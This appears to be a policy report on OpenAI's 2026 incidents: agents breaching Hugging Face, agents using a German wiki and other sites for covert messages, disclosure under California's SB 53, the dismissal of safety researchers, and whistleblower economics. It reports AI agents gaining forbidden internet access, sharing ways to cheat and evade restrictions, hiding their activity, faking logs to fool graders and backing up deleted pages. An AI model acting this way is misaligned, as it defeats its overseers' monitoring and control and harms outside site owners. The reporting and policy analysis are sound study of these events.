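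OpenAI first described the internal message board publicly in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The fuller account came on 26 August in a technical report and a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff linked an alert to agents exchanging messages but advised that the test could continue. Leaders handling a security incident on 5 July still didn't understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

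OpenAI wrote in the shorter post that some of these signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have".

OpenAI also invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Mission Local, their review covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore explain a great deal about the agents, but only insiders or a government investigation could reveal what OpenAI's managers had known and done.

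### Which models were already on the market

The break-in involved both a released model and an unreleased one:

- GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers. In the tests, OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than customers get.
- An internal research model, about the same size as Sol, did most of the damage. OpenAI never planned to release it, and only a small number of staff used it.

The Astra-related model that entered OpenAI's own systems was a third model, also unreleased. This may explain why KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites Bloomberg's count of three models in the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI's technical report attributes that attack to two.

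Neither Reuters nor OpenAI's August documents identify the model behind the wiki activity. It may have been one of several research models that OpenAI began training in May and June and didn't intend to release, but this is only a guess based on the timing.

The break-in revealed much more about the research model than about Sol, the model people could buy. The distinction affects what SB 53 requires, because a model that stays inside the company never needs a transparency report. The break-in is also weak evidence of how Sol behaves for customers. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure, it found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

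### What the outside researchers found

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki activity in late August by searching the open web for signs of unauthorized agents. Stan (2026) writes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off and that they weren't auditing OpenAI's systems.

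The wiki, DseWiki, is a site for German-speaking programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that agents made roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits. The agents shared ways to cheat, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

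The researchers had good circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, and much of the activity came from Microsoft cloud servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly. Nolan (2026) adds in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the posting stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down.

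Five days after the first Reuters article, Satter and Seetharaman described six sets of investigators' findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Their counts differed, but all who spoke to Reuters agreed that agents had used more than ten other sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Several investigators found the sites by searching elsewhere for text strings or usernames that agents had left on the wiki. These public clues were therefore enough to uncover many more sites without help from inside OpenAI.

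The wiki episode was less serious than the break-in. Satter and Seetharaman say the activity on the other sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. But Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, thought the agents were attempting to hack the German site when they tried to tamper with it. OpenAI disputed this.

The episode may also be better evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had asked the agents there to solve hacking problems. The researchers think the agents on the wiki were answering difficult research questions and were allowed only to read the web. If so, agents will get around restrictions and hide their behavior even when their task doesn't involve attacking anything.

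### What the insiders added

The anonymous sources added information about OpenAI itself to what the researchers had learned, which was mostly about the agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki activity weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

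An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. This denial did not address the four people's claim that others had also resisted a wider inquiry. The spokesperson also said the company had acted in good faith, worked with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents.

Later coverage made the insiders' account more dramatic. Nolan describes Reuters' sources as OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet, and reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had applied such pressure. Seetharaman and Satter, however, cite "people familiar with the matter", who could be employees, former staff, contractors or outside advisers. They describe resistance to a wider investigation, which need not have involved telling anyone to stay silent.

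It's also unclear when OpenAI found out. Reuters' sources said "weeks", but Satter and Seetharaman later wrote that the company had kept the agents' use of outside sites quiet for months. The visits to the wiki suggest that some employees may have known well before senior officials did. OpenAI confirmed the episode but didn't say what it had known or when.

The insiders' account, if accurate, shows that officials knew about the wiki activity and chose not to tell the public. The researchers didn't need insiders to discover the activity, and could probably have persuaded most people without them that the agents were OpenAI's. The visits by OpenAI employees also hinted that somebody knew. But researchers can't learn from a public website whether an executive received a report about the activity, or whether anyone opposed looking further.

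Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the danger of models cheating their way through the company's infrastructure had been a focus of the job, and that the difficulty of defending against it was one reason for leaving. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, also mentions media reports that someone had warned OpenAI its approach to training could cause such incidents. These accounts suggest that the break-in was foreseeable, but they don't reveal any new incident.

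### What OpenAI left out, and its reasons

OpenAI didn't mention the wiki in its 38-page technical report of 26 August or in the accompanying post. If officials had known for two weeks or more by 4 September, at least some of them knew before the report came out.

The report did say that OpenAI had found, in rare cases during training, that some models without permission to communicate found ways to leave messages for one another. It illustrated this with an example that it called hypothetical but representative. It did not disclose that agents had done this thousands of times on somebody else's website. Stan argues that OpenAI had a pattern of publishing categories of risk and withholding specific instances.

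OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity wasn't related to Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. This explanation is reasonable, since the title and introduction make the report's subject clear. But the wiki activity would have fitted just as well as other events OpenAI included that hadn't contributed to the break-in. OpenAI described agents' attacks on its own systems to give "a more complete account", and it covered activity on 26 May, though it had no evidence that this was connected to the break-in.

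After the break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer their questions. If that's right, OpenAI passed up an obvious chance to mention the wiki, though it didn't give Congress a false answer.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but it wouldn't say when the report arrived. OpenAI might have sent it in August or only after Reuters began asking questions. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki episode doesn't clearly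 fit either category.

OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing them. It said it was "past time" to create one and promised to publish a framework within weeks. A standard would be useful because a large developer may see agents break minor rules every day, and publishing every case would make the important ones hard to find.

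The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain everything. OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased model's escape on 20 July without one. It also didn't need one to answer two members of Congress or to contact the owner of a website that its agents had filled with messages. The operator of that site, DseWiki, had spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts it and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't been in touch.

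### Why California didn't require a report

The state had already decided that the break-in didn't have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it fell below SB 53's threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a more tentative conclusion in July. Most kinds of critical safety incident require harm that the break-in hadn't caused, so deception of the developer was the only remaining possible ground for requiring a report.

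Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deception, but public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

OpenAI disclosed more evidence of deception in its technical report 16 days after Snow spoke. It said models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs so that they wouldn't appear to have cheated. OpenAI added that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors relied on, and that the models were mostly trying to fool automated graders, not people. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

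This makes the case for a critical safety incident stronger than it was at the hearing. A court could treat the graders as part of OpenAI's controls, and SB 53 doesn't clearly require the deception to succeed. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models were reaching a level that could allow a real loss of control. The state would still need to connect the deception to a catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion may well be right, but it was based on an incomplete record.

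OES defended its position in September, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not address whether the agents' deception met the conditions for reporting.

Commentators mostly blamed the law. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought that bill would have allowed California to start setting up mandatory audits. Arnold and Llerena objected to a reporting rule that depends on facts nobody can establish without a report, such as whether an agent meant to deceive. They want companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose safety and security failures.

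Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If a company reports no incidents, OES can't easily tell whether the company had none or decided that the ones it had didn't have to be reported, and an employee may be the only person who can tell OES which is true.

The public wouldn't have learned much under a lower threshold either. Covino and colleagues note that state laws require little more than a summary even when an incident qualifies, and in California the summary would have gone to OES in confidence. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, wants the law to ensure that the public hears about incidents like the wiki episode at any company.

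### Could the insiders have used a protected channel?

Reuters' sources took a risk that SB 53 does nothing to reduce, because it doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Going to the attorney general might not have solved the problem. Even a covered employee would have needed to report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and much of what the sources told Reuters was probably neither:

- Keeping quiet about the wiki was probably legal. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose it unless the agents' deception amounted to a critical safety incident.
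- Resisting a wider inquiry was a violation only if it broke another rule, such as a promise to investigate in OpenAI's frontier AI framework.
- The messages on the wiki are worrying evidence about future models, but a plan to cheat on a test is a long way from a risk of mass casualties.

An employee might have had a better argument that OpenAI violated its framework. Shortly after the break-in, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) questioned whether the models had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity risk levels. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as "High", the lower level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. An employee who saw the company misclassify a model or skip safeguards the framework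 required would have had a violation to report.

Section 1102.5 might also apply, because it covers violations of any law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state carrying out the same intrusion on purpose would likely be breaking federal computer crime law. OpenAI didn't order the attack, so the comparison doesn't show that it committed a crime. But an employee with evidence about the ignored warnings of May and June could more easily show reasonable cause once the attorney general was investigating. That investigation led to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). This argument would be weaker for an employee who knew only about the wiki.

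Those early warnings also gave insiders what may have been their best chance to help. If the team that saw the message board in May had persuaded senior leaders to stop the tests, the break-in might never have happened. SB 53's internal reporting process is meant for concerns that don't reach the right people, and its quarterly briefings could have brought this one to directors. But the process covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53. In May the team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which few people would have called a catastrophic danger. To hear about stranger and smaller problems in time, a company has to invite reports about them, as OpenAI's own policy does.

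Going to the press had advantages over filing a protected report. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode the day after Reuters published its article. In a letter to the company on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that its agents had engaged in a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than it had previously disclosed. If the attorney general had received a report, he could have subpoenaed the company's records, which a journalist cannot do, but the public might have waited months to learn anything.

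Evidence that comes through the press is also harder to judge. Readers can't tell what jobs the four sources had, whether they saw the resistance themselves or only heard about it, or whether they had a grievance against the lawyers. The attorney general's investigators could ask about all of this and compare the answers with internal emails.

Nobody outside the state government and the people involved knows whether an insider also made a protected report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests. No insider is publicly known to have described the wiki before outside researchers found it, although several OpenAI employees had apparently visited the site. They may have been afraid to speak, or thought that messages on an abandoned wiki weren't worth reporting.

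## Dismissals and secrecy agreements at AI companies

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups OpenAI had invited to examine it. Wang was a program manager who co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI and the three former employees still disagree about whether the company punished whistleblowers or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. SB 53 may not protect the three even if their account is right.

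### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also denied that the firings were "about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but didn't disclose what they were.

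OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, the other group that OpenAI had invited to examine the break-in.

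Many people who work on security use disappearing messages by habit, so using them doesn't prove a leak. But a company has some reason to worry when it can't see what its staff told an outsider about its models. OpenAI may also have been unusually alert to leaks, because the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

### The researchers' account

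On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintain that they worked within the company's norms as these stood at the time. Each has a different story:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, aloud but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job. The investigation had no precedent, and the company was still working out its policies as it went along.
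- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. He says that he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department hadn't removed it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

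They also deny leaking to The Information. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information published an article about the difficulty of monitoring the model. Colleagues had also heard a rumor about a leaked board memo, but the three say OpenAI never raised this with them.

In their letter, the three argue that conduct OpenAI considered normal in September had become grounds for dismissal, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They don't quite accuse the company of retaliation there, but they went further on social media. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

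The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Balesni acknowledges sharing materials with outsiders, and the three researchers insist that they never shared anything confidential. OpenAI may still have considered those materials confidential after Balesni edited them. If managers let everyone ignore a clear written policy, the researchers could also have broken the policy while following the company's norms.

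On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

There seem to be no public reports that any of the three has filed a legal claim, under SB 53 or any other law. A claim might never become public if their contracts require private arbitration, and two months is not long to prepare one.

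### Who received the information

All three were probably covered employees under SB 53. Korbak had investigated why models like Astra had become harder to monitor, and Balesni tested models for misalignment. Wang's case is slightly less certain because her title was program manager, but safety cases assess the kind of risk the act describes.

Their main problem is that neither METR nor Redwood, which received the information, is a recipient listed in section 1107.1 or section 1102.5. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He commented before the researchers had given their side, and declined to judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

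Bullock's view makes sense as a general rule. If employees could send model designs to any nonprofit they trusted, a real leaker would have an easy excuse, and the nonprofit might have worse security than the company. That reasoning is less convincing when the company has invited an evaluator and assigned an employee to help. Even then, an employee who tells METR something embarrassing about a test has to rely on the company's goodwill.

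A narrow fix would protect what staff tell an evaluator about the subject the company hired the evaluator to examine. This would expose few secrets that the company hadn't already agreed to share. This protection would matter more in future, because Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. SB 53 makes that promise binding only if OpenAI puts it in its frontier AI framework.

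### Warnings to leadership

SB 53 can protect a letter to a company's leaders, because a person with authority over the employee is a listed recipient. But three things weaken the October letter's claim to protection. The researchers wrote it after OpenAI had fired them, so it can't have caused the firing. They also published it, and SB 53 doesn't protect publication. Finally, they warned that models are becoming harder to monitor and that this could end in catastrophe, but they didn't describe a specific danger or accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework.

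A claim would have to rest on what they told managers, executives or directors before they were fired. If Balesni had warned an executive, on good evidence, that OpenAI had dropped monitoring that its framework promised, that would have been a protected disclosure. If he had only argued that the industry should avoid designs that are hard to monitor, he would probably not have been protected, because that argument describes neither a violation nor a specific danger.

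According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two other OpenAI employees gave executives a more concrete warning months before the Hugging Face break-in. They said the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin doesn't name the two employees. The law covers warnings made to executives, so it would protect this one if the employees reasonably believed that the poor monitoring violated the framework.

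Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to retaliate against someone it believes may report a violation to the government. The attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week that news of the dismissals broke. If internal emails showed that managers feared what one of the three might tell the state, that person might have a claim without having reported anything, though no such evidence is public.

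### When the employer's reason is a leak

Many employers accused of retaliation will say that the employee broke a confidentiality rule. Suppose a researcher warns a vice president in August that the company has stopped monitoring that its framework requires. In September the company learns that the researcher has discussed model designs with an outside group, and it fires the researcher for this.

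The researcher must first link the dismissal to the August warning. This is possible even if the leak was real and the company was truly angry about it. A message in which the vice president complains about the warning might be enough, or an investigation that began the day after the warning.

The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researcher for the leak alone. Its best evidence would be that it had fired others for similar leaks even though they had never raised a safety concern. The researcher would look for colleagues who had shared just as much and kept their jobs. If the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired the researcher anyway, the researcher should still win, because the standard requires much more certainty.

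The company can't use this defense if the leak was itself a protected disclosure, as it would be if the researcher had sent the same information to the attorney general to show the violation.

The case is harder if a company found the leak only because the warning prompted it to search the researcher's phone. It might be able to prove that it fires everyone it catches leaking, but not that it would have caught this person without the warning. A company that checks all its staff in the same way could defend the firing much more easily.

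Disappearing messages would make the trial harder for both sides, since neither could show whether the researcher had revealed anything harmful. The company would probably be hurt more because it has the heavier burden of proof, unless it could show that it fires people just for using such messages with outsiders.

In a case against OpenAI, Korbak could point out that the company gave him no written reason, and Wang could point out that she reported her own mistake. But OpenAI would have to meet this high standard in justifying each dismissal only if the researcher first proved that a protected disclosure contributed to it. No public information so far clearly shows that either researcher made such a disclosure.

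### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI had a very similar dispute in spring 2024, when California had no law specifically for AI whistleblowers. It fired two researchers for alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relied on one person who knew about the situation and couldn't establish what the two had leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested the leaks were about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project on reasoning, mainly because the only major recent leak had been about it.

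Aschenbrenner gave a different explanation in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo criticizing OpenAI's defenses against theft by foreign spies. After a security incident, he shared it with board members, and the company gave him a warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him for sending a safety document to three outside researchers, although he had removed what he considered sensitive. He said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

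SB 53 might now protect a memo like Aschenbrenner's. He would have been reporting a violation if the memo showed that the company had broken the security commitments in its frontier AI framework, but not if it only asked for better security. He could also have reported a danger, but he would have had to explain how theft of the model could lead to a catastrophe listed in the act, such as the thieves using it to build a biological weapon.

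The act still wouldn't protect the document he sent to outsiders. If the memo was protected and his account is accurate, the memo would have been a contributing factor in his dismissal, and OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him over the document alone.

Another possible reason for the dismissal is that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. If OpenAI fired him for being on the losing side, SB 53 would be no help, because it doesn't protect employees from being fired over internal politics.

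### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes OpenAI exit agreements that permanently barred former staff from criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing company equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He believed that refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth, a sum news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. He didn't plan to reveal anything specific but wanted to be free to criticize the company later. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he couldn't speak about everything.

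On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements. OpenAI soon told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It also dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from them unless the terms were mutual. Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, and removed them from its standard agreements that summer.

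SB 53 would now make OpenAI's old agreement unlawful where it blocked protected disclosures, and taking away someone's equity for making one would probably be retaliation. But the act doesn't stop a company from paying people not to criticize it in a newspaper. It's also unclear how much the act helps people who have already left, because it defines a covered employee as "an employee" without mentioning former employees.

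Some companies have gone further than the act requires. AIWI cites scores the Future of Life Institute gave companies for making clear that their secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators about AI risks. It isn't publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

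### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Six stayed anonymous, including four current OpenAI employees. The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments, which SB 53 meets only in part.

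The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks. SB 53 bans such agreements only where they would block a protected disclosure. The signatories also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the company, regulators and a suitable independent organization. The act requires only an internal channel, and only at large frontier developers. If the legislature had adopted the outside channel too, a group like METR might have been a protected recipient in 2026.

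The third request was for a culture of open criticism, which would be hard to require by any law. The fourth was that companies shouldn't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, a protection that SB 53 doesn't provide.

The table applies the act to each episode, assuming that everyone involved was a covered employee.

| What people did | Would SB 53 protect it now? |
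|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner gave board members a security memo | Only if it showed a violation or a catastrophic danger |
| Aschenbrenner sent a document to outside researchers | No |
| Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement | Not directly, but the agreement could no longer block protected disclosures |
| Whistleblowers complained to the SEC | Only if they reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53; section 1102.5 covers violations of other laws |
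| Thirteen people published the "Right to Warn" letter | No |
| Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety groups | No |
| Balesni discussed monitoring with executives and board members | Only if he reported a violation or a catastrophic danger |

### How much these cases reveal about AI risks

These cases are better evidence of what worries safety staff than of what AI models do. Aschenbrenner was worried about spies, and Kokotajlo believed OpenAI was close to building AI as capable as people and wasn't ready for it. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of such AI felt a "chilling effect" inside the company. Platformer complained that the "Right to Warn" signatories offered few details, and the letter contains no new finding about a model. The signatories' confidentiality agreements may partly explain the lack of detail, but readers still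 couldn't check the claims.

The October 2026 letter has somewhat more substance. In it, Korbak and two colleagues mention that Korbak worked on the root cause of a drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models". That is close to a misalignment finding, because a model that people can't monitor could more easily hide what it is doing. But The Information had already reported the problem, and the three quote a public statement by Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI scientist, that monitorability was getting worse. The letter mainly confirms that people who worked on the problem every day were worried about it.

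Whether OpenAI treated the three fairly doesn't settle whether they are right about the models. Models could be getting harder to monitor even if all three broke the rules, and retaliation by OpenAI wouldn't show that the models are dangerous, because companies sometimes punish people who are wrong.

A few disputes at one company also can't show how common such worries are. The three researchers mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about the pace of AI development. The petition is better evidence that concern is widespread, although signing it with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than reporting your employer to the state.

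The biggest problem is that the public hears only about cases that someone discloses. According to a post that AIWI cites, more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, which by some accounts date back to 2017. Almost nobody outside the company knew about the terms until Kokotajlo refused them, because everyone who had signed was forbidden to mention them. The absence of known disputes of this kind at another AI company is therefore only weak evidence that its employees feel free to speak.

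## What research on other industries shows about insider reports

Other industries have had whistleblower laws for decades, and economists have studied how employees, companies and authorities respond to them. Employees uncover more large corporate frauds than auditors or regulators do, so staff at AI developers could plausibly reveal a lot too. It is less clear whether protection from retaliation, which is nearly all SB 53 offers, persuades many more people to speak. Most of the evidence also concerns fraud, which is easier to prove than misalignment.

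### How acting on every report can silence employees

An authority will usually want to investigate a credible report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013) show in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* that an authority can end up with no reports if it investigates every report it receives and never investigates without one.

Their model has a company that may break the rules, an employee who would know about it, and an authority that decides how often to investigate with and without a report. The company can't see whether the employee has reported it, but it can see an investigation begin, and it can threaten in advance to punish the employee if that happens.

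One of their examples gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units:

- Breaking the rules earns the company 3.
- An investigation costs a guilty company 10 and an innocent one 4.
- An investigation of a guilty company is worth 3 to an employee who reported it and 1 to an employee who didn't.
- An investigation of an innocent company costs the employee 2, so nobody makes false reports.
- Each unit of harm that the company does to the employee costs the company 5.

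Suppose the authority investigates every company that an employee reports and no others. An investigation then proves that the employee talked. The company threatens a punishment of 3, which cancels out what the employee would gain by reporting, so the employee stays silent. No investigation follows, and the company keeps the 3 it earned by breaking the rules without carrying out its threat.

Now suppose the authority investigates half of the companies that employees report and a quarter of those that nobody reports. An employee who stays quiet is no longer safe, because the company may be investigated anyway and would punish the employee for it. To keep the employee quiet, the company has to raise its threat to 5, and it would have to carry out that threat a quarter of the time. It would then lose 25, on top of the 10 it loses from the investigation.

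The table shows the company's average result under each policy.

| The authority investigates | Company obeys the rules | Company breaks them and lets the employee report | Company breaks them and silences the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported companies, no others | 0 | −7 | +3 |
| 50% of reported companies, 25% of others | −1 | −2 | −5.75 |

Under the second policy, the company does best by obeying the rules, even though the authority ignores half of the reports. With these values, the cheapest policy that keeps the company honest is to investigate about 35% of reported companies and 12% of the others. This protection burdens honest companies, because the authority investigates some of them even though nobody reported them.

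Penalties for retaliation wouldn't help under the first policy, since a company that never carries out its threat never pays them. But the model assumes that the company would carry out its threat if it had to. In practice, a law like SB 53 may help by making employees doubt that their employer would risk a lawsuit.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer one real example, which they call merely suggestive. Until 2004, the British panel that checked public companies' accounts investigated only when somebody complained. The company's own auditor was usually best placed to complain, but would also have been the obvious suspect. The panel then began investigating companies that nobody had complained about as well, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. Accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time, so the new policy may not have caused the increase.

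Under this model, an authority also shouldn't take silence as good news, because a company that nobody complains about may be honest or may have frightened its staff. The two economists suggest raising both investigation rates in the same proportion and seeing how reports change. If the share of companies that employees report falls from 30% to 10%, at least 20% of companies must have been breaking the rules before the change. This method requires a large number of companies. SB 53 probably covers only about five, so California couldn't distinguish a real change from chance.

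The idea of giving reporters cover is more useful to California. Legislators cut a requirement for independent audits from SB 53. Those audits could have protected employees as well as checking companies, because a developer questioned after an audit couldn't have been sure that anyone had talked. Without routine checks, a developer that gets an unexpected question from the state about a missing test has reason to suspect the few people who knew about it.

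### Protecting beliefs and protecting facts

SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger or violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2018), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested a simplified version of this rule in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Nearly all of the 600 participants were students, and each took part under only one set of rules.

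Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions. The employer could earn 50 extra points by harming the third party. The employee could report the employer to the prosecutor, truthfully or not. The prosecutor could find out whether a report was true only by spending 20 points on an investigation, which always revealed the facts. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee unless the rules protected that person. About half the employees were unproductive, and employers earned more by replacing them, so an unproductive employee had a reason to seek protection even when the employer had done nothing wrong.

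The table compares three versions of the rules.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if an investigation confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who made a false report when there was none | 23% | 81% | 19% |
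| Productive employees who made a false report when there was none | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protecting every report led to more true reports, but also to so many false ones that prosecutors became less willing to investigate. With these payoffs, a prosecutor who cared only about money should have investigated only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was 71% without protection but only 58% when any report earned protection. Some prosecutors investigated anyway, particularly those who were generous to strangers in a separate game.

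The extra reports did little to catch wrongdoers. Multiplying the rates together suggests that an employer who misbehaved with an unproductive employee faced an investigation about 75% of the time without protection, but about 64% of the time when any report earned protection. Employers didn't behave any better either. Those with unproductive employees misbehaved in 39% of cases when any report earned protection, compared with 20% when only confirmed reports did.

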